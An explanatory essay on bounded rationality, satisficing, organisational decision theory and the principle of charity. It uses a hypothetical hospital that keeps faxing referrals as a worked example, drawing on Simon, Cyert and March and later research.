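# Bounded rationality and hidden reasons: explaining organisations that seem to act unreasonably

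## What can explain a choice that looks unreasonable?

Organisations often do things that look foolish to outsiders. Economists, organisation theorists and philosophers explain this in two main ways. The first is bounded rationality, which means making decisions in pursuit of a goal with limited information, time, attention and computing power. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon made this idea central to the study of organisations. The second is a hidden local reason, which is a cost, constraint, goal, piece of information or internal conflict that outsiders do not see but that makes a choice sensible to those who made it. The distinction matters because better information may help an organisation whose staff never noticed an alternative, but not one whose staff noticed it and had grounds to reject it.

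A hypothetical hospital sends 50,000 referrals a year to outside specialists, all by fax. For each one, a clerk prints the letter, feeds it into the machine, waits for the confirmation slip and files it. A visitor watches for a morning and works out that a fax costs about €2 in staff time, paper and line rental, while an email would cost 50 cents. The visitor concludes that the hospital wastes €75,000 a year and that its managers are unreasonable.

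Real health systems are close to this. *A Unique Way to Axe the Fax Through Using Business Automation Workflow* (Tian, Wierts and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 88% of physicians in Ontario still share patient information by fax. Britain's National Health Service called in 2018 for an end to faxing by April 2020, but in 2023 one in six of its trusts, which run its hospitals, still used fax machines.

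### What the visitor compares the hospital with

Anyone who calls a choice unreasonable, as the visitor does, is comparing it with a benchmark, the choice they consider ideal. A benchmark depends on a goal, a set of options and a body of information. In notes on Simon's book *Administrative Behavior*, Simonsen quotes Simon's claim that if human rationality had no limits, the theory of administration would consist of a single rule: always select, from the alternatives available, the one that best achieves the goal. Nobody can apply even that rule without specifying the goal, the available alternatives and what people know about their effects.

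Without noticing, the visitor has assumed that the goal is the lowest cost per referral and that the options are fax and email, and has relied on one morning's watching plus a general idea of how offices work. Changing the goal, the options or the information can change the verdict. If the hospital cares most about never losing a referral, €1.50 for a confirmation slip may be cheap. If the law forbids ordinary email for patient data, the real alternative is an encrypted platform, and the visitor has never looked up its price. The clerk may also know that a third of the specialists don't read their email.

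Whether a choice looks unreasonable also depends on how strict the benchmark is. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) contrasted his own theory with what he called the classical theory of "omniscient rationality". He noted that the economist Gary Becker used "irrational" for any deviation from maximising utility, which included what Simon called bounded rationality. The two men could therefore agree on everything a purchasing manager did and still disagree about whether to call it irrational.

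A choice can also look unreasonable because people within an organisation have different goals. The hospital's finance director wants lower costs. The outpatient department wants its referrals to arrive, and its manager also wants to avoid being responsible for a data breach before she retires. *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* argues that, unlike a single person, an organisation forms its beliefs through several separate processes, and that it can pursue conflicting plans because sub-units that disagree each got the plan they wanted. The essay offers no data and makes individuals seem more consistent than they are, though it acknowledges their weakness of will and self-deception. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Simon's award describes the firm similarly, with each decision-maker looking for a satisfactory solution to his own problems while taking account of how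 others are solving theirs.

So it helps to separate the hospital's interest from an actor's stake, which is what that actor stands to gain or lose from a choice. Faxing could be a poor choice for the hospital but a good one for the manager who keeps it going.

### Why the hospital might still fax

Perhaps the hospital faxes referrals because nobody ever looked for an alternative, such as email. Suppose its target is to send every referral within two working days, and faxing meets it. Managers have other things to worry about, so they pay little attention to a process that meets its target. Simon called this form of bounded rationality satisficing, which means searching through options one after another and taking the first that is good enough.

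A rule may also determine the choice. Austria has a rule on this one, though it counts against faxing. Weber (2025), in *Umstellung von Fax auf neue elektronische Kommunikationsmittel im Gesundheitsbereich*, explains to Austrian doctors that sending sensitive health data by fax has been banned since 1 January 2025, under a law that allows only encrypted channels that comply with data protection. That law would also exclude ordinary unencrypted email, so a visitor who knew of the fax ban and recommended plain email would still be proposing an unlawful method.

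An organisation can also be constrained by the people it communicates with. A hospital that depends on practices that can only receive faxes will still need a fax line, whatever software it buys. Tian and colleagues identify the main barrier to electronic referral in Ontario as the need for sender and receiver to be on the same platform. They built a bridge that let doctors send referrals electronically to 224 fax-only practices, partly in the hope that those practices would then switch. By the end of 2023, about nineteen months after the start, 14 had switched.

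The stake explanation is based on what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose. Suppose the switch would cost the IT department €90,000 in installation and support, while the savings would be clerks' time in the outpatient clinics. The hospital would recover the money in little more than a year, but the head of IT, who has to sign, would overspend her budget and her department would get none of the savings.

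Finally, the visitor may have the costs wrong. Most of the €2 is the clerk's time, and freeing an hour of it saves no money unless the hospital cuts the job or finds the clerk other useful work. Somebody would also have to phone the specialists who did not answer their email. Counting these costs may eliminate the €75,000 saving, in which case the hospital's behaviour needs no special explanation. This case is hard to distinguish from a hidden local reason, because the cost the visitor overlooked is also a reason for the hospital to keep using fax.

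Several of these explanations can be true at once. Jayasinghe, Issac and colleagues (2026), in *Digital referral experiences within Australian general practice*, interviewed ten general practitioners and six practice managers about how they refer patients with chronic lung disease. One doctor attributed the continued use of fax to habit and a lack of training. Others said that some specialists give no email address, that hospitals prefer fax for certain referrals, or that the electronic systems break down so often that they need a backup. One valued the proof of delivery: "at least with fax you know they've received something." Five of the six managers used both fax and digital tools. Fixing any one of these problems would have left other reasons to keep using fax.

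The sample is small, and the researchers included only people who had already used digital referral systems. This excluded any practice that had never thought of replacing its fax machine, so the interviews probably make hidden reasons look more common, and plain inattention rarer, than they are.

### Axioms, mistakes and bad luck

The doctor who trusts the fax machine is reasoning from an assumption about how it works. An actor's axioms are the facts and values it takes for granted when it reasons. "A confirmation slip means that the referral has arrived" is a factual axiom, and "a lost referral is worse than a slow one" is a value axiom. People in organisations seldom choose all their axioms for themselves. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) quotes Simon's definition of an organisation as a pattern of communications and relations that gives its members much of the information,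 and many of the assumptions and goals, that they use in their decisions. For example, a new clerk learns on the first day that fax is the safe way to send a referral, and may never have reason to doubt it.

Factual axioms can be wrong or only partly right. Tian and colleagues recorded every error on their fax traffic over ten months and found that 38% of delivery attempts failed, most often because the line was busy. Their software retried automatically, and 97% of the referrals got through without anyone resending them by hand. Fax therefore alerts senders to many failures, which some of the Australian doctors could not say of their electronic systems. It is less useful for confirming who picked up the page. One practice manager in the Australian study said she could not guarantee that a fax reached the right destination.

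Acting on a false axiom isn't necessarily a mistake. From here on, a mistake means a choice that the actor would itself reverse on learning facts it could have found at a cost worth paying. Suppose email would save the hospital €75,000 a year, or €375,000 over five years, and a proper review of the options would cost €5,000. If the managers had reason to think there was a one in ten chance of finding such a saving, the review was worth €37,500 to them on average, and failing to commission it was a mistake. If, given everything they knew, the chance was one in a hundred, the review was worth €3,750, and they were right not to commission it, even though email was cheaper all along. A choice also isn't a mistake if the facts wouldn't change the actor's mind. The head of IT who blocks the change to protect her budget harms the hospital, but she isn't making a mistake, because she wouldn't reverse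 her choice on learning how much the clinics could save. She may know already.

A mistake is also different from a bad result. Suppose the hospital does commission the review, moves to email on good evidence, and loses a week of referrals to a cyberattack the following month. The decision may still have been the best one available given what the managers knew. A neighbouring hospital that never considered the question can keep faxing referrals during the same attack, but its good luck doesn't make its decision any better.

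### Not wanting to and not knowing how

In *Why organizations fail*, a survey of theory and cases, the economists Garicano and Rayo (2015) focus on organisations that were poorly designed from the start, and set aside those that failed through bad luck. Every business is a bet on how tastes and technology will fit together, and even a well-designed firm may have to close if the bet goes wrong. In poorly designed organisations, they argue, people fail to act together because they do not want to, which is an incentive problem, or because they do not know how to, which is a problem of bounded rationality.

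For the people who do not want to, they simplify a model by James Dow and Enrico Perotti. Two people share a firm's output *V* equally. A new technology would raise output to *μV*, with *μ* between 1 and 2, but it would also shift power inside the firm: the person whose skills suit it would take a fraction *μ*/2 of the larger output, and the other would keep 1 − *μ*/2. The loser can refuse to cooperate. The firm then lives off its goodwill and produces only *G*, which is less than *V* and which the two again split equally. Refusing pays whenever

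*G*/2 > (1 − *μ*/2)*μV*.

Suppose *V* = 100, *μ* = 1.6 and *G* = 80. With cooperation the firm makes 160, of which the winner takes 128 and the loser 32, down from 50. The loser gets 40 if she refuses to cooperate, so she refuses. The winner foresees that he too would get 40 instead of his present 50, so he does not adopt the technology. The firm stays at 100 when it could have made 160, even though neither of them has reasoned badly. Garicano and Rayo stress that this result depends on the assumption that the winner cannot compensate the loser. If he could commit to giving her 20 of his 128, she would cooperate and he would adopt the technology.

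Their main case is the New York Stock Exchange. The Cincinnati exchange went electronic in 1978, but by 2005 New York had only a hybrid system. They attribute the delay to the exchange's specialists, who traded on the floor and stood to lose from automation. An outsider could easily have blamed it on an old institution's failure to understand computers.

In the survey's starkest case of people not knowing how to act together, US Air Force jets shot down two US Army helicopters over a no-fly zone in Iraq in 1994. Nobody involved had anything to gain from this, but the two services used the same acronyms for different places and did not share the codes that identify aircraft as friendly.

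In *What Do Managers Do?*, Gibbons and Henderson (2012) ask why good management practices spread so slowly between firms, and they find four answers in earlier research. Managers may not know that they are behind; they may know it but not know what to do; they may know what to do but lack the incentive; or they may know what to do, want to do it and try hard, but still fail to get the organisation to do it. Managers in the fourth group are neither unwilling nor ignorant, so a simple division into those two types leaves them out. Gibbons and Henderson also describe models in which the laggards are only "seemingly similar" to the leaders, because the same practice would cost them more in ways that nobody has measured, which means the visitor is judging them against the wrong benchmark.

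Garicano and Rayo's division leaves out that possibility because they start from organisations that have failed. A hospital that faxes because the law requires it has not failed at anything, so an outsider who asks only whether its staff are unwilling or unable has already assumed a failure. Even true failures can involve both unwillingness and inability. When Garicano and Rayo check their scheme against the ten largest American bankruptcies between 1980 and 2014, they attribute the collapse of General Motors and Chrysler to several causes, including conflicts of incentive that distorted communication and working languages that did not match.

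Garicano and Rayo acknowledge the limits of such sorting. They warn that hindsight can make chance look like predictable failure, and they offer their cases "as parables rather than as direct evidence of causal links". In a footnote, they consider why an organisation would adopt a bad structure in the first place. They list the designer's bounded rationality, weak leadership and psychological bias as possible explanations, but decline to choose between them because the evidence seldom gives a detailed view of what the designers were thinking. They say this even of large failures, which they value as material because the post-mortems are unusually informative. The visitor to the hospital, with one morning's notes and a price for email, has much less evidence.

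## How does bounded rationality shape what an organisation does?

In 1934 Simon was in roughly the same position as the hospital's visitor when he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies argued continually about how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children's play, though they seemed to agree on the programme's purpose and neither seemed to want the other's territory. According to Simon's economics books, they should have shifted money from one activity to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. In his Nobel lecture, Simon recalled concluding that they didn't do this because they couldn't. Nobody could measure what an extra dollar achieved in either use. Even their rough ideas about it clashed, because one man thought of a playground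 as a green space in a grey city and the other as a place where children played together with adult guidance.

### What Simon rejected and what he put in its place

Puzzles like this one gave Simon the theme of *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He argued against the textbook "economic man", who knows all his options and their consequences and can rank the results on a single scale. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, quotes the book's reasons for thinking that nobody decides this way. People know only fragments of what will follow from a choice, can't fully anticipate how much they will value a future outcome, and think of very few of the possible actions. Simon nevertheless described behaviour in organisations as "if not wholly rational, at least in good part intendedly so", in a passage reproduced in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*.

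Simon later granted that the book had described bounded rationality mostly in terms of what it lacks. His *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) supplied a mechanism. It keeps the usual parts of a theory of choice (the options, their possible outcomes and the value of each outcome), but the chooser considers only some of the available options and sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of giving each one an exact value. The chooser then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

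This can save an enormous amount of work. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. Simon used a procedure of this kind on two such positions to look for a line of play that led to a clearly won game, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

Setting thresholds also works when people have no common scale for what they want. Simon allowed for several thresholds at once, for example one for each member of a group. If the hospital's finance director will accept any method that costs under €3 a referral, and the outpatient manager any method that loses fewer than one referral in a thousand, they can agree on a method that meets both thresholds without deciding how many euros a lost referral is worth. That method may be neither person's favourite.

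In a companion paper published in 1956, Simon argued that simple rules can serve an organism well because the structure of its environment makes its choices easier. He thought that organisms adapt well enough to get by but do not, in general, optimise.

Twenty years later, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon gave the underlying distinction its usual names. He called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the actor's goals, given the conditions and constraints the actor faces. For example, once prices and nutritional requirements are fixed, the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets those requirements has a right answer, which doesn't depend on who looks for it or how. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". For some problems this is the only useful standard. A shortest route through a large number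 of cities exists, but no computer has time to check every route, so it makes more sense for a travelling salesman to ask which method finds a good route in reasonable time. The visitor to the hospital was judging a result, the fax. To judge the procedure, the visitor would have to know what else the managers were doing with their time.

### Satisficing, worked through

As a procedure, satisficing goes like this:

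1. Set an aspiration level, the threshold that counts as good enough.
2. Inspect the next option and pay the cost of inspecting it.
3. If the option reaches the level, take it and stop.
4. If it doesn't, go back to step 2. After a long run of failures, lower the level. If good options turn up easily, raise it for next time.

Suppose that the values of the options are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each option costs 2 to inspect, and that there is always another one to look at. With an aspiration level of *a*, the chance that any given option is good enough is (100 − *a*)/100, so the search takes 100/(100 − *a*) inspections on average. The option that ends the search lies somewhere between *a* and 100, and is worth (*a* + 100)/2 on average. The net result is therefore

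(*a* + 100)/2 − 200/(100 − *a*).

| Rule | Options inspected, on average | Value of the option taken, on average | Net of inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first worth at least 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| Take the first worth at least 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78 |
| Take the first worth at least 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Take the first worth at least 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| Inspect 50 and take the best | 50 | 98 | −2 |

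The best level is 80. The thorough searcher in the last row finds the best option of anyone but ends up worse off than if she hadn't searched at all. Choosing a smaller number of inspections in advance only partly solves her problem, because she keeps paying for inspections after a good option has turned up. The best fixed number is six, which nets about 74.

Simon's 1955 paper explains why a level of 80 also nets 80 in the example above. In an appendix, he considered someone selling a house who receives offers day by day, and showed that the ideal acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing and carrying on. But to calculate that price, the seller needs to know the probabilities of all future offers. Simon thought that a real seller would start high, watch what came in and adjust. This rougher method loses little in the example, since settling on 70 instead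 of 80 lowers the result by less than 2 points.

A manager with an aspiration level of 70 might take an option worth 74. To see every option, the manager would have had to spend time or money finding each one. A visitor who is later given the complete list, without having to search, and sees an option worth 97 will think that the manager chose badly.

Some satisficing choices look odd even when the chooser has inspected the better option. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes a traveller who wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of her conference, with three stars and a continental breakfast. She turns down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later books a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. Her rule treats a $149 room the same as a $1 room. Under it, anything she forgot to list doesn't count, and a very low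 price can't make up for an extra mile. Organisations that buy from a checklist of minimum requirements can be expected to make the same kind of odd choice.

### The bounds that organisations add

Simon thought organisations exist largely because individuals can't comprehend and calculate enough on their own. People divide a problem among specialists and replace goals they can't measure, such as improving the district's health, with goals they can, such as sending referrals within two days. This makes the work possible, but each person sees only part of the problem.

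Simon and his colleague DeWitt Dearborn tested this by giving executives a description of a company from a business-school casebook and asking what its main problem was. Simon reported that sales and accounting executives mostly found a sales problem, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organisation. None of them had a department in the company to defend, which suggests that people can favour their own department's goals without any conflict of interest, simply because of what their work has taught them to notice. Simon acknowledged that self-interest and the desire for power also influence which subgoals people adopt, and in real organisations it is hard to separate these motives from the effects of experience.

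Routines, the procedures an organisation follows without deciding afresh each time, save even more thought. A hospital that sends 50,000 referrals a year can't discuss how to send each one, so somebody decided once and clerks have applied that decision ever since. The drawback is that no single referral prompts anyone to reopen the question, even if the reasons for the decision disappeared years ago.

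Rank also affects what people pay attention to. In the passages that Simonsen quotes, Simon describes authority as a relationship in which the subordinate, as a general rule, lets a superior's decisions guide his own without weighing each one. This frees him to think about other things, usually the ones his superiors ask about. If the chief executive asks every Monday about waiting times in the emergency department, her managers will know a great deal about them. But a problem that is obvious to a clerk, such as the cost of a fax, may never reach anyone with the power to change it.

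*Administrative Behavior* is fairly optimistic about how well such arrangements work. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* criticises Simon for this, citing his comments on the design of a British battleship after the First World War. He thought the planning procedure brought in every kind of expert without any hindrance from the lines of authority. The essay contrasts this with the Second World War, when Frederick Lindemann repeatedly interfered with the physicist Patrick Blackett's attempts to put anti-submarine warfare on a scientific footing. It describes organisational thinking as "locally rational" and "rarely coherent over the whole organization". Two examples can't show how common either outcome is, but the criticism does identify a gap in Simon's account. He explained carefully why each person's view is limited, but said much less about why the limited views should add up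 to a sensible plan.

### Cyert and March's four mechanisms

The economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March worked with Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and took up this problem in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). *Perspective—Administrative Behavior* treats their book as the culmination of the approach Simon began in 1947. They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things, and proposed four mechanisms to explain how such a coalition makes decisions.

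They called the first quasi-resolution of conflict, meaning that people live with their disagreements instead of settling them. The sales department wants a full warehouse so that no customer has to wait, and the finance department wants as little money as possible tied up in stock. Each department has its own target, and management deals with whichever one is causing trouble instead of calculating the best compromise. An outsider who sees the firm fill the warehouse in spring after customers complain and empty it in autumn after the bank complains concludes that the managers can't make up their minds.

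Firms can do this because they have what Cyert and March called organisational slack. They give members of the coalition more than is needed to keep them, whether in wages, dividends, staff or comfort. Slack absorbs shocks, though to an outsider it looks like waste. It also makes firms harder to predict. Simon pointed out that a firm with slack can operate far from any optimum, so its response to an event depends on its own procedures as well as the situation.

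Uncertainty avoidance is the practice of arranging things so that nobody has to forecast. Managers react to last month's results instead of predicting next year's, and they make the world more predictable with long contracts and industry conventions. For example, Simon cites a 1939 paper in which R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch reported that firms often set prices by adding a fixed mark-up to their average direct cost. According to economic theory, they should have looked at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. An economist sees prices that ignore demand, but the manager may have no usable estimate of demand, and the mark-up lets her set a price quickly without one. If her competitors use a similar mark-up, she can also roughly predict their prices.

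In Cyert and March's firms, search is problem-driven. People look for new solutions when they have a problem and stop when it goes away. They search close to the symptom and to what they already do, and their training influences what they find. An outsider would see a hospital ignore email for ten years, then hold an urgent meeting the week a lost referral reaches the newspapers. The meeting might well end with a decision to add a second fax line. Busy signals caused most of the failed fax deliveries that Tian and colleagues recorded in Ontario. If a busy signal was the trouble here too, a second line fixes it, and nobody has further reason to ask whether the hospital should be faxing at all.

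Finally, organisations learn, and one of the things they learn is what to expect of themselves. Cyert and March wrote this year's aspiration level as a weighted average of last year's level, last year's performance and the performance of comparable organisations:

*A*<sub>*t*</sub> = *α*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *α*<sub>3</sub>*C*<sub>*t*−1</sub>,

where the three weights add up to 1. Suppose the hospital aims to send 90% of its referrals within two days, manages 80%, and knows that its neighbours manage 82%. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, next year's target is 85.4%. If nothing else changes, the year after that it is 83.1%, and eventually it settles at 80.8%. The hospital hasn't improved at all, but it has gone from missing its target by ten points to missing it by less than one. An outsider who remembers the original target sees a decline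 in standards. People inside see a target that has become realistic, and they have lost most of their reason to search.

Organisations also learn which problems to attend to and where to look for answers. Simon noted that several theories of this kind predict a firm would come close to maximising its profits if its environment stayed the same for long enough, but they generally assume it won't stay the same that long.

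### When it pays not to ask

People would gladly be rid of the limits described so far, but Alvesson and Spicer (2016) argue in *The Stupidity Paradox* that organisations also discourage thinking that their staff are able to do, because not thinking is useful in the short run. Staff who don't ask awkward questions get their work done and get along with colleagues, and managers get an upbeat workplace. The harm comes later, when something that nobody questioned goes wrong.

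Their main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks hired scientists to build mathematical models of financial products that bundled safe loans with very risky ones, and the models treated the bundles as safe. A few people at various levels pointed out the problem, but almost everyone ignored them. Senior managers had little idea of what was happening in their banks, and many of the modellers admitted they didn't understand how their models matched reality, but none of this mattered while markets were rising.

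Alvesson and Spicer draw on many years of studying organisations, but their opening evidence consists of stories, some of which have other explanations. In one, a student intern largely wrote a government report on a new area of policy, and her manager told her that the most important thing was to have one or two impressive PowerPoint slides. Alvesson and Spicer found this "really stupid". It may have been, but the manager may also have known that ministers would look only at the slides, in which case his advice was sound and the problem lay with the ministers.

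The banks are an awkward example for a different reason. Alvesson and Spicer write that bankers didn't ask hard questions mainly because they didn't understand the models. A banker who understood the models but kept quiet to protect a career would have had a hidden local reason. Not understanding them is a limit of knowledge, which gives less support to the claim that organisations discourage thinking that people are able to do.

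### Is a bounded choice economical, well adapted or biased?

People who accept that rationality has limits still disagree about what those limits do to a choice. Many economists treat thinking as one more cost. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, on this view boundedly rational people turn out to be maximisers after all, once someone has listed all their constraints. The economist Christopher Sims gave the idea a precise form, called rational inattention, in which people choose how closely to look at the world before acting. They maximise

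E[*u*(*a*, *x*)] − *λI*(*a*; *x*).

Here *x* is the true situation, *a* is the action and *u* is the payoff. The mutual information *I*(*a*; *x*) measures how closely the action depends on the true situation, and so how much the chooser has to learn before acting. *λ* is the payoff given up for each unit of attention.

The formula shows why managers might ignore a question. Suppose either fax or email is better, and picking the right one is worth *s*. With information measured in natural logarithms, managers ignore the question if they already give one answer a probability above 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*/*λ*</sup>). When *s* equals *λ*, this threshold is 73%, so managers who are 90% sure that fax is better never look into it. If *s* triples, or the effort that attention takes (*λ*) falls to a third, the threshold rises to 95%. The same managers then investigate until they are 95% sure of whichever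 method they pick.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule can outperform a more complex calculation when it fits its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tallying, which means counting the points for and against and giving each the same weight. When researchers had only small samples to learn from, tallying predicted new cases better than linear regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights. With few cases, regression partly fits its weights to chance. But the rule has to match the problem. In a comparison across many data sets, no single simple model did well on all of them, although almost every data set had a simple model that predicted it well.

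Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky emphasised errors that consistently go in one direction. One is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. In 1992 they estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much. The encyclopedia also cites a 2024 meta-analysis that found a smaller average of 1.97, and experiments with small or repeated stakes in which people showed no loss aversion. At a ratio of 1.97, a manager would refuse an even chance of gaining €150 or losing €100, because the possible loss would weigh as much as a gain of €197. A hospital that refused hundreds of such bets a year would miss out on a lot of money.

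The same behaviour can support more than one of these views. Simon describes experiments in which people had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% one symbol and 30% another. Always guessing the more common symbol would have been right 70% of the time, but almost nobody did this. People tried to extrapolate a pattern, guessed each symbol about as often as it appeared, and were right 58% of the time. This is a clear and systematic error, but it is also what one would expect from people who habitually look for patterns, which is useful almost everywhere except with random sequences.

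How best to change an organisation depends on which of these reasons explains its behaviour. Managers who keep the fax because the question wasn't worth their time may reconsider if someone gives them the figures. If they follow a rule such as "don't replace equipment that works", the figures matter less than whether new equipment in their hospital tends to fail. And if they are giving double weight to the possible losses, they may refuse even if they believe the figures.

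### Deciding how much to think

Simon objected that counting thought as a cost makes the decision-maker's problem harder, because besides estimating supply and demand, she now has to estimate the costs and benefits of estimating them more accurately. The statistician Leonard Savage had a similar worry. The strict theory would require someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that no theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox.

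Thorstad illustrates the resulting regress with the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. Thinking about it takes effort, which raises the prior question of how to decide. Answering that question takes effort too, which raises the question of how to choose a way of deciding, and so on without end. If a rational choice requires a rational answer at every level, nobody can finish making one.

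Some theorists have answered by proving mathematically that the series of problems converges under certain conditions. Thorstad objects that these models are very unlike the situation of people with limited minds. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that people should at some point stop deliberating, act, and be content with a satisfactory result. Thorstad agrees that they should stop, but thinks satisficing doesn't explain why stopping is permissible. People still have to choose an aspiration level and the order in which to look at the options, and they can deliberate about both choices.

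His own reply is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if no other available action has a higher expected value, and a way of deciding is rational if no other way has a higher expected value after accounting for the time and effort of using it. Neither verdict determines the other. People face only the levels at which they can make a choice, which on many views means the first few, and at higher levels the best choice may be to do nothing.

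Thorstad illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Both their answer and the shortcut that led to it are wrong. But a general policy of trusting quick answers and checking them only occasionally may still be right, because checking everything would take too much time.

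This is a good answer to the claim that bounded rationality is incoherent, and it suits organisations particularly well because different people often decide at different levels. A director gives a committee until Friday to choose a supplier, and the committee decides to compare three bids and picks one. The choice of supplier may be poor even though comparing three bids was sensible, or the director may have allowed too little time. A drawback is that Thorstad has to call the traveller's hotel booking irrational even if her way of choosing was the best available to her. Simon would have called the booking procedurally rational, so his disagreement with Thorstad, like his disagreement with Becker, is partly about words.

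### What bounded rationality predicts

If people satisfice, they should stay with what they have for as long as it meets their aspiration level, whatever happens to the alternatives. A maximiser would compare fax with email again each time email got cheaper. A hospital that satisfices wouldn't be checking, so the price of an email could fall from 50 cents to 5 without anyone there noticing.

Boundedly rational organisations can be expected to start searching for alternatives after a failure, so the timing of change depends much more on when something goes wrong than on when a better option becomes available. The search should also be local and brief, and if it finds nothing, expectations should fall until the old performance is acceptable again. An organisation may therefore replace a tolerable system after one embarrassing week but keep a much worse one that has never caused embarrassment.

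Behaviour should also change when information becomes easier to get or calculations become easier to do. In the worked example, the best aspiration level is 100 − √(200*c*), where *c* is the cost of inspecting an option. If *c* falls from 2 to 0.5, the best level rises from 80 to 90, and the average search lengthens from five options to ten. Simon reported some agreement that American firms had substantially reduced their average inventories after formal methods for calculating when and how much to reorder came into use. Before then, the firms had lacked a practical way to work out how much stock they could do without, so they had held extra that they presumably never wanted.

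Better information like this would not lift a legal ban on email or persuade a head of IT who is protecting her budget. But even when the information is easy to get, it can also fail to change an organisation whose people are only boundedly rational. The figures have to reach somebody who has the time to read them and the authority to act, and in the kind of workplace that Alvesson and Spicer describe, the person who brings them up may regret it.

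## Why assume at first that the actor reasons sensibly?

Suppose a visitor shows the hospital's managers what email would save, and they carry on faxing. The visitor can't yet tell whether nobody with authority read the figures or somebody read them and had grounds to say no. Philosophers, accident investigators and programmers have recommended much the same starting assumption for such cases, which is that other people hold mostly sensible beliefs and reason mostly well from them. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

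For an observer of organisations, the principle works as a procedure for examining one decision-maker at a time:

1. List the actor's stake in the choice.
2. List its axioms, values as well as facts.
3. List the options it could see when it chose.
4. Ask whether the choice follows from these lists.

The observer judges the reasoning only after the fourth step, and judges the axioms separately.

The outpatient manager wants referrals to arrive and no data breach before she retires. She trusts confirmation slips, thinks ordinary email is insecure and has never heard of encrypted platforms. Given these goals and beliefs, faxing is the sensible choice, so her reasoning is fine. Her trust in the slips is less justified, and she may not know about the best option.

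Assuming at first that someone reasons sensibly can still reveal bad reasoning. Suppose a hospital employee knows about an encrypted platform, believes it is lawful, cheaper and more reliable than faxing, and would lose nothing by switching. He wants to keep faxing because the hospital paid for a new fax machine last year. That money is gone whichever method he chooses, so his conclusion doesn't follow from his own assumptions.

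A visitor who only watched the manager and the deputy wouldn't see the difference, because both send faxes. Faxing follows from some premises and not from others, so the visitor can't judge their reasoning without knowing their premises. The difference also affects the remedy, since the manager lacks a fact, while the deputy has the facts but needs someone to point out the fallacy.

### What the philosophical arguments prove

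The phrase "principle of charity" began with a narrow puzzle about names. Siantonas (2023) recounts that the philosopher N. L. Wilson imagined a man called Charles who makes five statements about "Caesar". Four are true of Julius Caesar, but the fifth is that Caesar was married to Boudica. Under Wilson's rule, the name refers to whoever makes the most of Charles's statements true, which is still Julius Caesar.

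The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the idea to a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. If her translation has the speakers asserting that it both is and isn't raining, Quine thought she should suspect the translation, because a speaker's "silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Siantonas compares this to David Hume's argument that, when judging reports of miracles, we should accept the less unlikely of two unlikely explanations.

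Quine's argument rests on a comparison of probabilities, so its conclusion depends on how well the linguist knows the language. Suppose a beginner's errors make one sentence in 20 look like a contradiction, while speakers really contradict themselves in one sentence in 1,000. When a contradiction turns up, bad translation is 50 times as likely to be the cause. If, after ten years of study, her errors produce a false contradiction in only one sentence in 5,000, a real contradiction is five times as likely as a bad translation.

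This reasoning applies easily to organisations, because it concerns the observer's errors as much as the actor's. After one morning, the hospital's visitor is in the beginner's position. However, people hardly ever assert outright contradictions, but they make poor purchasing decisions more often. So when something in an office makes no sense to the visitor, she has less reason than the linguist to blame her own understanding.

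Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued that we need charity to understand anyone at all. We can't work out what people believe without knowing what their words mean, or what their words mean without knowing what they believe. He imagined a companion who watches a ketch, a two-masted boat, sail by and admires the "yawl", a slightly different kind. Either the companion has misjudged the boat or he uses the word unusually. We can consider these two possibilities only because we assume that he sees a boat, on water, with masts. If we supposed him wrong about all of that as well, we couldn't say what his remark was about, so we couldn't ascribe any beliefs to him, even false ones.

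If the argument works, it proves that an interpreter must regard most of a person's beliefs as true. Someone with mostly true beliefs can still make a bad decision. The outpatient manager has to be right about patients, specialists and telephones before anyone can credit her with a false belief about email, but she can still be wrong about email. In *Rationality and Charity* (1983), the philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett doubt even the general claim. They point out that anthropologists can understand a people's belief that sex and procreation are unrelated without supposing that there is any truth in it. They also cite the philosopher Colin McGinn, who argued that an interpreter can start by seeing which objects people interact with, without presupposing that their beliefs are true.

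Davidson's account of action is more useful for studying organisations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he explained an action by pairing a belief with a desire. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. The lists of stakes and axioms explain a manager's actions in the same way.

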